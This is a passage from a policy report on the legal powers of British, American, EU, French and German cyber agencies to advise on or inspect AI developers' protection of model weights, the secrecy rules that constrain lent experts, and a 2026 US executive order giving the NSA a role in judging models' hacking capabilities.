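| ANSSI | Yes: Decree 2009-834, art. 3 | Yes, if the state has named it a vital operator: Defence Code, art. L.1332-6-3 | Not from a vital operator | Yes, against a vital operator: art. L.1332-7 |
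| BSI | Yes: BSI Act, § 3(1), nos. 2, 16 and 17 | Yes, if the company falls under the act: §§ 61 and 62 | Not from a covered company | Yes: § 65 |

### GCHQ and the NCSC

The NCSC's legal powers are those of its parent, GCHQ. Section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows GCHQ to intercept communications and interfere with equipment, and to advise on cryptography and "other matters relating to the protection of information".

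GCHQ may give this advice to the British government, which includes AISI. It may also advise any other organisation or person, in Britain or abroad, where it considers this appropriate, so the NCSC could advise an American developer directly. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* originally let GCHQ advise bodies outside government only if they had been chosen in a way that the Prime Minister specified.

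GCHQ may intercept communications and interfere with equipment only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or against serious crime. These limits don't apply to its advice. The NCSC could therefore tell AISI about a developer's careless handling of passwords without having to show that a foreign state was involved.

The Act's wording fits assessments of developers' security at least as well as it fits the capability testing that the NCSC has publicly helped with, because model weights are information and the assessments help protect them from theft. The law therefore doesn't explain why the NCSC's known work for AISI has focused on what models can do.

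The Act gives GCHQ no right to enter a company's offices, demand its documents or fine it. GCHQ does have a power to interfere with equipment, but breaking into a developer's network without permission would need a warrant and have to serve one of the three purposes, and it would be an intelligence operation rather than an assessment.

Section 4 also requires GCHQ's director to ensure that the agency discloses information only as far as its functions require, or for criminal proceedings. A warning to a regulator would probably qualify, because advising government is one of those functions. But the section doesn't mention civil fines, so a company facing one could argue that GCHQ had no need to hand over evidence. Britain doesn't yet have an AI regulator that could bring such a case.

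### The NSA

The NSA's authority over other organizations' security is limited to national security systems, which are mainly classified, military and intelligence networks. National Security Directive 42, from 1990, made the NSA's director responsible for overseeing the protection of these systems. A 2022 presidential memorandum let the director issue binding orders to the agencies that run them. An AI developer's research network does not count as a national security system merely because the developer's models matter to the United States.

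If Cyber Command installs a commercial model on a classified network, that copy becomes part of a national security system, and the NSA can require the military to protect it. But a spy could steal the same weights from the developer's own servers, where the NSA has no such authority.

The NSA can help civilian agencies under Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. Section 2.6(c) allows intelligence agencies to provide technical knowledge or expert staff to any federal department or agency. The lending agency's general counsel must approve each use of expert staff, which may slow a loan to CAISI. The order doesn't require the borrower's work to be military or secret, although the rules on paying for loaned staff still apply.

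Federal law also requires NIST, which houses CAISI, to consult the NSA when it writes security standards for civilian government systems. This duty doesn't cover AI testing, but Congress could use it as a model for one that does.

The NSA can examine a developer's defences only if the developer agrees. A defence contract could require that agreement. A company that failed the examination might then lose the contract, but the NSA couldn't fine it.

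### CISA

Congress has described CISA's powers in much more detail. Section 652 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in govinfo's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*, directs CISA to provide expertise to owners of critical infrastructure "upon request". Section 659, in govinfo's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, extends technical help to federal and non-federal bodies generally, again on request. CAISSI or a developer that isn't critical infrastructure could therefore ask for help, but neither could insist on it, because CISA's director has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom to help.

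CISA could examine an AI developer's systems thoroughly if the developer consents. Its response teams can look for unauthorised activity and recommend improvements, and they may include private specialists if the developer approves. A team could combine CISA staff who have investigated break-ins with an outside engineer who understands how companies train models.

The compulsory power in section 659 is too narrow to replace that consent. If CISA finds a device on the internet that has a known flaw and appears to belong to critical infrastructure, but can't tell who owns it, it can issue a subpoena to identify the owner. That wouldn't help an assessor, who already knows which company to visit. Each subpoena can also cover no more than 20 devices or systems, and CISA must tell the owner that any further contact is voluntary.

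Congress wanted these limits. When it expanded CISA's work in 2014 and 2021, it specified that the new laws created no authority to regulate the cybersecurity of private critical infrastructure, and that companies didn't have to ask for CISA's help or follow its advice.

Congress has granted stronger powers where it saw a specific danger. Section 652 still lists a programme under which the government could inspect private chemical plants and impose fines, but the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. A similar programme for AI developers would need a new law.

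Another section, 681e, generally bars federal, state and local governments from using the incident reports a company files with CISA to regulate that company. The protection doesn't clearly cover what CISA staff would learn during a voluntary assessment. A developer might want similar protection before agreeing to an assessment, but that would make the findings much less useful to a regulator.

#### Help for state regulators

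Officials enforcing California's and New York's frontier AI laws may want CISA's help too. CISA must appoint a cybersecurity coordinator for each state. On request, it may train state officials, share information about threats and help them carry out security policies. Section 655, in govinfo's *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, also provides for support to state and local governments. Most of the help listed in section 659 is for protecting the states' own systems. CISA could clearly teach a New York official how to recognise an intrusion, but examining a developer's defences for a state enforcement case would require a broad reading of the law. CISA's director could also refuse to help, which seems likely under an administration that opposes state AI laws.

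### ENISA

ENISA's founding law, Regulation 2019/881, makes it an adviser to EU institutions and member states, so the AI Office can ask it how to interpret a developer's security documents. ENISA can also help governments deal with cyber incidents, but only "Member States who wish to request it", according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act*. ENISA can't order a company to open its data centre, which is one reason it had to wait for Anthropic's agreement before it could test Mythos.

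In January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the regulation and revising ENISA's mandate, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and help respond to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. These tasks would involve ENISA more directly in handling real attacks, but they don't include inspecting AI developers.

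The proposed changes to certification may matter more. The National Law Review reports that ENISA would maintain the EU's certification schemes and would normally have to draft a new one within a year of a Commission request. The Commission also wants to let organisations certify their overall security, whereas the current schemes cover products and services. The Commission could then ask ENISA for a scheme for frontier developers, with requirements drawn from RAND's levels.

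A developer could show such a certificate to the AI Office as evidence that its protection was adequate. But certification would remain voluntary unless another law required it, and a company with weak defences would have little reason to apply. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to approve the proposal.

### ANSSI

A 2009 decree made ANSSI France's national authority for information systems security. ANSSI coordinates security work across government and inspects the state's systems, so it has a clear basis for advising French ministries and INESIA.

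ANSSI's powers over companies come mainly from France's Defence Code. The state names certain companies "operators of vital importance" because the country couldn't easily function without them. As the code stood in 2025, the Prime Minister could require these operators to submit their systems to security checks by ANSSI or an approved firm, at the company's expense. Managers who broke the rules risked a fine of up to €150,000. The list is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes Mistral.

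A 2023 law separately requires software publishers to tell ANSSI about serious flaws in their products and about break-ins that could significantly affect those products. If an intruder tampered with a model that a company sold in France, the company might have to report the tampering. The duty applies less clearly to theft of the model's weights, because copying them leaves the product unchanged.

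In 2025, the French parliament was also considering a bill to implement NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. Under the bill, ANSSI would supervise thousands more companies, but a separate commission would decide on penalties.

### The BSI

The BSI belongs to the interior ministry and is Germany's central body for information security, according to lexmea's *BSIG 2025* (2025). Germany rewrote the BSI's founding act to implement NIS2, and the new version took effect on 6 December 2025, more than a year late, according to the law firm SZA's note *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026).

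The act gives the BSI several grounds for helping the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's main AI regulator. The text that the Bundestag, the federal parliament, printed before the vote allows the BSI to advise federal bodies on information security and support those that supervise it. The BSI may also share what it learns about security risks and defences when other bodies need this for their own tasks. One item requires the BSI to cooperate with the financial regulator. There is no such item for an AI regulator, so cooperation with the Bundesnetzagentur has to rest on the general provisions unless the law that implements the AI Act adds one.

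The BSI's powers over a company depend on its category. Under § 61, the BSI can check the most important companies without suspecting a breach. To check a company in the next category down, it needs facts suggesting that the company has broken its duties, according to the section reproduced by lexmea. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025) allows fines for companies in either category that fail to take the required security measures or disobey certain BSI orders.

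Two other powers apply even if the company is in neither category. Under § 14, the BSI can examine IT products on the market and demand technical details from their makers. This could cover software built on an AI model, but not the developer's offices and research network. Under § 15, the BSI can scan systems reachable from the public internet for known weaknesses, as part of its work to protect federal systems, and must tell the owner what it finds. A scan might reveal an unprotected server, but it couldn't show whether an employee can copy the model's weights.

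The BSI can also lack the legal power to use what it knows. In October 2025, it told parliament that it couldn't use its knowledge of attackers and their tools outside government networks. It wanted permission to search the internet for servers that attackers were using. The next month, parliament widened the BSI's scanning power, but to find vulnerable systems rather than attackers' servers. A later bill would help the BSI detect preparations for attacks and give it ways to stop them.

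### The national security exemptions in EU law

The AI Office can't compel ANSSI or the BSI to lend it anyone. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act likewise says that the Act does not affect member states' national security powers, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. This covers civilian cyber agencies as well as spy agencies.

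Suppose the AI Office asks France for the analyst who knows most about how a particular foreign intelligence service breaks into research laboratories. France can refuse on the ground that her work protects national security, or it can send a colleague who understands networks but has never worked on that service. The Office would then have a useful engineer but still lack the knowledge that only governments have. Another treaty provision, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lets France withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

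The agencies' best experts on state attackers are also the most likely to do national security work. France's ANSSI is part of a national defence and security body, and the tasks of Germany's BSI include helping the country's intelligence services analyse attacks on computer systems.

The exemptions don't cover everything these agencies do. EU law creates the task of supervising companies under NIS2, so a government would struggle to argue that an inspector who does only that is doing national security work. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that a national measure doesn't escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. But this does little to help the AI Office borrow cyber experts, because no EU law requires member states to lend them, even if their reasons for refusing are weak.

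Developers can't use the exemptions as easily. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a model to the public and also to an army must still protect it under the Act.

### Are frontier developers critical infrastructure?

Classifying AI developers as critical infrastructure would give some cyber agencies much stronger powers over them. Neither the EU nor any of the four countries seems to have created a critical infrastructure category for frontier developers. Germany's act covers critical services in sectors such as energy, health, water, finance and information technology, and doesn't list AI separately.

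One reason is that these laws mainly deal with services that might stop working. In Germany, a service is critical if its failure would cause serious shortages or endanger public safety. The American definition similarly covers systems whose "incapacity or destruction" would badly damage the country. A thief who copies model weights destroys nothing, and the developer's customers may not notice.

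A developer could still be covered because of another part of its business. NIS2 applies to cloud computing and data centre services, and large providers of either are normally "essential entities", the category with the strictest supervision. Google and Microsoft both develop models and sell cloud services. It is less clear whether a company that only sells access to its own model counts as a cloud provider. The legal definition requires customers to be able to access and manage a flexible pool of computing resources, and someone who sends questions to a chatbot doesn't obviously manage any.

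Some smaller developers might instead count as research organisations, which NIS2 places in the less strictly supervised category of "important entities". The German definition covers bodies whose main aim is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. It could include a young AI laboratory, but probably not a company that earns most of its money from a finished product.

A covered company's duties extend to protecting against theft. The German act counts any event that compromises the confidentiality of data as a security incident, even if every service keeps running. An inspector could therefore ask about the systems that hold model weights, although the law contains no measures specific to them.

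But the inspector might not come from ANSSI or the BSI. NIS2 assigns cloud and data centre companies to the country of their main establishment in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries, so Ireland could be responsible for them even though France and Germany have larger cyber agencies. NIS2 would allow Ireland to ask France or Germany for assistance. ANSSI would have a better claim to supervise Mistral, which is French and has started to sell computing capacity as well as models.

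The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place security duties on large ones. These could include the data centres where a developer trains its models. The NCSC would advise the regulators that enforce those duties, but it wouldn't inspect data centres itself.

Labeling AI as critical infrastructure would change least in the United States. The federal government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, last confirmed in 2024, includes information technology but has no separate sector for AI. Even if officials added one, CISA would still have to wait for a developer to ask for help.

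## What do secrecy rules keep lent experts from sharing?

A cyber agency may have the legal power to help an AI regulator or safety institute but still be unable to tell it everything relevant. The expert it lends may know secrets she can't share there, such as which products a foreign intelligence service has broken into. She will also learn AI developers' secrets, and the developers may fear that she will take these back to her home agency, which in Britain and the United States also collects intelligence.

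The rules protecting the secrets of an expert's home agency are much stricter than those protecting AI developers' secrets. The agency's rules can leave an AI regulator with good advice that it can't explain to a company or defend in court. The law protecting developers' secrets has gaps, particularly when the home agency wants the information.

### Who may read classified information

Governments classify information by how much damage its release would do. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) classifies information as "Confidential" if its release could damage national security, "Secret" if it could do serious damage, and "Top Secret" if it could do exceptionally grave damage. The EU has a fourth, lower level, "Restricted", for information whose release would be disadvantageous.

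Under the American order, people may read a secret document only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information. Even if everyone on a CAISI team had a top-level clearance, an NSA expert might be free to discuss a compromised device only with the engineer examining it.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) requires a clearance for the three upper classification levels, but only a briefing and a need to know for Restricted documents. If ANSSI could write a warning that needed only a Restricted classification, everyone at the AI Office working on the case could read it. For anything more sensitive, AI Office staff would need clearances, which depend on vetting by their countries of nationality. There seems to be no public figure for how many staff have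 a clearance.

The Commission and ENISA also need a formal arrangement before they can exchange classified documents, and the Commission must first inspect how ENISA protects such documents. Common rules for all EU bodies would simplify this, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that officials were still redrafting them in June 2026.

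American officials may classify a collection of facts that are harmless individually if together they reveal something that qualifies for protection. Weaknesses in systems that matter to national security can qualify. If CAISSI's reviewers list a developer's network devices, its administrators' working hours and its overdue repairs, that list could be classified, and the company's own engineers might then need clearances to read it.

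### Criminal penalties for sharing too much

In Britain, the strictest rule applies to members of the intelligence services. They include NCSC staff, who work for GCHQ and are the people AISI would most want to borrow. The UK Parliament's *Official Secrets Act 1989* (1989) makes it a crime for them to disclose any information about intelligence work without lawful authority, and prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did harm. For most other civil servants, including AISI's, such a disclosure is a crime only if it causes damage or would be likely to. A minister can serve a written notice that extends the stricter rule for five years to an AISI engineer who works closely with the agencies. The maximum sentence under either rule is two years in prison.

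A civil servant has lawful authority to disclose something when she does so in accordance with her official duty, so a loan agreement should state what the expert may tell AISI. If the terms are vague, the expert has to guess, and she will probably share too little because she could go to prison for guessing wrong. The Act gives her a defence if she reasonably believed she had authority, but few people would want to rely on it.

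The NSA specialises in intercepting communications, and American law has a separate crime for disclosing classified intelligence obtained that way. Under section 798 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully gives such information to an "unauthorized person" faces up to ten years in prison. That term can cover a whole agency, so an NSA expert on detail to CAISI can't assume that her new colleagues may hear about an intercept because they also work for the government. The President, or someone else with the power to do so, has to authorise them first.

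In an emergency, the White House's 2009 order lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people without clearance when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Responding to a foreign state's theft of a leading model while it was happening might count as defending the homeland, but a routine assessment of a developer wouldn't meet either condition.

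### Why the originator decides

Under a principle called originator control, the body that produced a piece of intelligence often decides who else may see it. Within the US government, an agency may by default pass classified information to another agency without asking the originator, as long as the recipients meet the usual conditions. But the originator can mark a document to require its permission, so the NSA can stop CAISI from passing on information the NSA gave it.

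EU bodies give the originator of a classified document more control. The European Commission needs the originator's written consent to declassify a document or lower its classification level, and the originator can be a member state. The Council of the EU has the same rule. If France gave the AI Office a secret report, the Office couldn't remove the most sensitive paragraph and treat the rest as public without France's written consent.

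Control over shared secrets matters most between allies, because the country that shares a secret bears most of the risk. If the target of an intercept learns that someone is listening, it can change its equipment, and the country that made the intercept loses its source. Clarke argued in *Judgment undermines intelligence co-operation* that allies share little of value unless the recipient promises to keep it secret.

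American and British law both back up this promise. The American order presumes that disclosing a foreign government's information without authorisation harms national security. In Britain, the fact that another state supplied information in confidence may be enough to show that disclosing it would be damaging.

A British court tested the principle in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The judges wanted to publish seven paragraphs about his mistreatment, based on information the CIA had given to MI5. According to a High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the Foreign Secretary had warned that disclosing American documents "would seriously harm" intelligence sharing. The government argued that the information belonged to the United States and that Britain had no right to release it, according to the UK Human Rights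 Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010). The Court of Appeal ordered publication in February 2010. An American court had already made public findings about his treatment, which weakened the case for secrecy.

The White House said it was "deeply disappointed", but American officials played down the harm to intelligence sharing, according to Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010). The dispute doesn't prove that one disclosure ends cooperation, but a displeased ally can share less, much as British testers were left without an American company's newest model in September 2026. An agency that depends on allies has good reason to ask them before it tells an AI regulator anything.

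### One secret in three documents

Suppose an ANSSI analyst on secondment to the AI Office reads a developer's account of its defences. A single remote-access gateway separates the company's office network from the machines that hold its model weights. Before she left Paris, she read a secret report that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with the gateway's software updates. The report relies on intercepts that the NSA shared with France.

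An expert lent by ANSSI can't tell the colleague at the next desk about an operation she knows of through NSA information. Even crossing out a gateway on a network diagram could reveal that France knows about the operation. She has to ask ANSSI what she may disclose, and ANSSI has to ask the NSA.

While she waits, she can ask the company questions that any competent assessor would ask, such as how it would notice a tampered update. She should ask this about every product that protects the weights, because asking only about the gateway would hint at the secret.

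If the NSA agrees to a limited release, the analyst could help write three documents:

| Document | Readers | What it could say |
|---|---|---|
| Classified annex | Cleared officials who need the information | A named foreign service has controlled the manufacturer's update server since March. Intercepted messages are the source. |
| Advice to the AI Office | Staff without clearance | Don't count the gateway as a barrier. Ask the company to add a second, independent layer and to search its records for unusual connections. |
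| Penalty decision | The company, its lawyers and the court | One device separated office computers from the weights. The company kept no record of data leaving the protected network. |

Putting secret material in a separate annex lets more people read the rest of the file. A 2009 White House order tells American officials to do this where practicable when only a small part of a document is secret.

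The advice lets uncleared staff act, but it has the same weakness as the NCSC's unexplained warning in the earlier AISI example. The analyst might want to say that the problem began in March, so that the company knows which records to search. The NSA could reasonably object, because the intruders would learn from the date how much of their operation someone had seen.

The Commission can't rely on the annex in the same way when it decides on a penalty. Under the AI Act, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. It must also give reasons for its decision.

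In this example, the Commission loses little by leaving the secret out. Relying on one device without keeping records is a weakness even if nobody has tampered with the device. It would also be unfair to fine a company for not knowing something that only intelligence agencies knew.

The case would be harder if the company had two layers of defence, kept good records and followed all the public advice, but secret intelligence showed that a foreign state could defeat both layers. Without that intelligence, the Commission would have little basis for a fine. It would do better to request extra protection and consider a penalty only if the company refused. Even then, the company could argue that the request was unjustified, and the Commission would have to explain why it made the request.

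### Secret evidence in court

A closed court procedure lets a judge consider evidence that one side, such as a company, isn't allowed to see. Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 permits this in civil cases in the higher courts when disclosure would harm national security. The company and its own lawyers leave the room, and a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the company's interests.

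Without a closed hearing, the evidence often has to be kept out of the case, so the judge can't rely on it either. A closed hearing could therefore let the regulator defend a sound decision that it otherwise couldn't. It could also help the company, because a special advocate can challenge weak intelligence that would otherwise have influenced the regulator untested.

The main drawback is that the special advocate can't discuss the secret evidence with the company without permission. Suppose the intelligence is right about the gateway, but the company had replaced it in February. One of the company's engineers could correct the mistake in a minute, but the advocate can't ask her. The judge may also keep part of the judgment secret, which prevents other developers from learning what the law requires of them.

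Britain has no AI regulator that could impose such a fine, so the question is more pressing in the EU. The General Court, which would hear a developer's challenge to a Commission fine, has its own rules for secret material but no special advocates. Its judges check whether the material is relevant and whether it needs to stay secret, and can ask for a summary the company may read. They may rely on evidence the company hasn't seen only as far as strictly necessary, and must take into account that the company couldn't respond to it.

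The judges also need to see the evidence. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about a man on an EU terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that if the authorities withhold evidence even from the judges, the court must decide without it. The NSA could refuse to let France send its report to the court in Luxembourg, and the Commission would then have to defend its fine using only the remaining evidence.

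American law offers less help to a state that needs to use secret evidence to fine a developer. The Classified Information Procedures Act sets out how to handle secrets in criminal trials, but not in civil cases. In a civil case, the federal government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which normally bars both sides from using the evidence and can end the case.

### What protects the developer's secrets

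Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep companies' trade secrets and source code confidential. An ANSSI or BSI expert working on a case would have to comply. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

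Article 78 of the EU AI Act has no special rule for experts who return to a cyber agency, even though they can remember which company had weak defences after their files are deleted. It also leaves authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. This is sensible when an assessor discovers a flaw that also affects hospitals, but someone must check that the warning leaves out details of the developer's network.

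Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article has no similar provision for sharing with foreign intelligence services.

In the United States, companies have to rely mainly on the terms they negotiate. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order calls for "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, disloyal insiders and nondisclosure.

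The order also calls for limits on how the government uses what it receives. These limits matter because an agency can exploit a secret without disclosing it. If NSA staff discovered a flaw in a product that protects a developer's weights, a nondisclosure clause wouldn't stop the agency from using the flaw to break into foreign networks, but a clause limiting the NSA to testing and repair would. CAISSI's testing agreements with developers don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain such a clause.

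British law gives a developer less protection against this kind of reuse. Under the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give GCHQ information that it needs for its functions, even if they promised to keep it confidential. GCHQ may use what it learns through one function for any of the others. An NCSC expert could therefore study a company's defences for AISI and lawfully report a useful flaw to colleagues who gather intelligence.

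The Act permits this but doesn't require it, so the NCSC could promise in its loan agreement with AISI not to do it. The developer would have to trust that promise, since it would be unlikely to discover a breach.

### Freedom of information requests

Developers may also worry that journalists or competitors could request their secrets from the borrowing body. In Britain, such a request is much less likely to succeed if GCHQ is involved. Section 23 of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* exempts information that GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. The exemption applies even when another public body, such as AISI's parent department, holds the document.

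The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains in its *Section 23* that the department doesn't have to show that release would cause harm, and normally doesn't have to weigh the public's interest in seeing the document. If AISI assessed a developer without GCHQ's help, the department would probably have to rely on exemptions that do require this weighing, such as the one for commercial interests.

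Tribunals interpret "relates to" broadly, but the ICO expects public bodies to consider separating material whose connection to an intelligence agency is too remote. In a case about a British drone strike in Syria, a tribunal found that section 23 didn't cover some of the government's legal advice, although other exemptions kept it secret. AISI's description of how it scored a model might likewise be separable from the NCSC's notes on real intruders.

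Section 23 also lets a public body refuse to confirm whether it has any relevant information. If someone asked for an NCSC review of a developer's defences, AISI's department could give the same answer whether or not the review existed. So the lack of published assessments is weak evidence that none have taken place. The exemption can cover fairly ordinary documents. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2018), the Information Commissioner allowed the government to withhold its guidance on answering requests about cyberattacks.

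FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains that the main American exemption, by contrast, covers information that officials have properly classified, so the NSA's involvement alone doesn't exempt a document under it. But a separate 1959 law protects information about the NSA's activities and staff, so a requester could still have trouble finding out what the agency did for CAISI.

### What publication would give attackers

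There are good reasons to keep much of this information secret. Details of the assessors' methods can help attackers for longer than a list of a developer's weaknesses, which is useful only until the company fixes them. If attackers know which records an assessor checks for signs of a break-in, they can focus on altering those records or use a route that leaves no trace in them.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to the June order's classified benchmark, arguing that hidden criteria make decisions hard to contest. But she acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

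Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where governments publish at least some of their criteria or records. The comparison is useful for general standards, such as how many layers of defence a company needs. It is less convincing for the details of a test, because publishing how assessors look for intruders helps intruders, while a drug trial has no adversary who could use its published methods.

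A government could still publish a lot without helping thieves. It could report how many developers it had assessed, what standard it used, and how many serious weaknesses remained after six months. It could also describe individual flaws once companies had fixed them. Britain's reports on Huawei's equipment show that officials can publicly discuss weaknesses in a company's security. The case for secrecy is much stronger for current intrusions and the ways agencies detect them.

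Officials can also misuse secrecy to protect themselves. The White House's 2009 order forbids them to classify information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. It also encourages cleared staff to challenge bad classification decisions, but outsiders can't do this for documents they don't know about.

Legislators can do some of this checking privately. Section 798 of the U.S. Code allows people to give intercepted intelligence to congressional committees that lawfully demand it, so a committee could ask why the NSA had withheld a warning from CAISI. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, but a different parliamentary committee examines the department that AISI belongs to. Unless the two committees coordinated, each might see only part of a joint assessment.

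## What changes when the cyber agency becomes the judge?

In most of the arrangements described so far, a cyber agency advises and another body decides. President Trump changed this in the United States on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The order lets the NSA's director decide when an AI model is good enough at hacking to need special handling, while NIST, which houses CAISI, only advises.

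The order calls for measuring what models can do, but not for judging whether a developer could stop a spy from copying a model's weights.

### Who decides under the order

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for access to models, according to the text the White House published. They had to consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House.

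| Task | Who does it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST |
| Decide on "covered frontier model" status | The NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director, and other defence officials where appropriate |
| Set up the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
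| Choose the "trusted partners" that get models early | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

CAISI doesn't appear in the text. It can contribute to the benchmark through NIST, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST before making the decision on covered models.

The order's wording on that decision is ambiguous. It requires the three agencies to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Hickok interprets it to mean that the director decides whether each model has crossed the threshold. On either reading, the NSA helps write the test and makes the final decision on a crucial part of it.

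A designation has modest legal effects. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models, so the NSA's director can't use a designation to block a release or fine anyone.

But a developer may not feel free to refuse. While officials were designing the framework, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. If she is right, the NSA's view of a model could have more influence than the order gives it.

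### CAISSI after the order

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asked CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The sources also said that in May the White House had made CAISSI take down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In that announcement, NIST had called CAISSI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

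Some officials were upset with Cairncross for exerting more influence over model testing. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI also defended CAISI and called for it to get more resources. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

On 5 June, Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI and national security. Its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISSI, according to the same report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the memorandum tells the NSA (through its security centre) and several other security bodies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support.

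The June memorandum therefore comes closer to addressing developer security than the order does. But it has the agencies help the companies, so NSA specialists could find that a developer's weights were poorly protected and not tell CAISSI.

Some of CAISSI's work has come out despite the halt to its publications, including its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released two weeks after the order. In October, CAISSI published the incident guidance with CISA and the NSA, and the company Scale released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). None of these shows how a leading American model performed. The Journal's sources had said the halt would last while the government implemented the order. But in November, three months after the framework's deadline, CAISSI still wasn't publishing its research,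 according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

#### Influence and independence

CAISSI also lacked a permanent leader. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISSI, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

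Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI has strong technical staff but little influence. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, and CAISI appears to have tested one of the models only days earlier. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome seems to have depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

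Transformer also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their published reports on their new models, credited AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISSI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISSI's work, because CAISSI may have reported its findings privately. But it suggests that AISI can more easily show what its testing achieves.

In autumn, the White House took closer control. On 4 October, the Associated Press reported that Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, would lead a new Super Intelligence Force (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the claim.

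Critics fear that officials could soften CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Political pressure is a separate danger from the one the order creates, because it could lead an evaluator to produce a misleading result even if the NSA had no part in the test.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's functions into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish or ignore the centre. The bill wouldn't necessarily give CAISSI a part in the NSA's classified decisions.

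### A framework nobody has published

The administration said it had met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. It wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The administration had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

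Later that month, the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude models with openly available weights, ExecutiveGov reports. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening companies that release cheaper models. But early testing is especially useful for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after people have downloaded copies. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra at hacking during 2027. An American one could be released without going through the NSA's programme, though CAISSI can still test it after release.

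It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under the framework. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and linked its talks with companies to the new programme. But he didn't confirm that the programme was fully running or that any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

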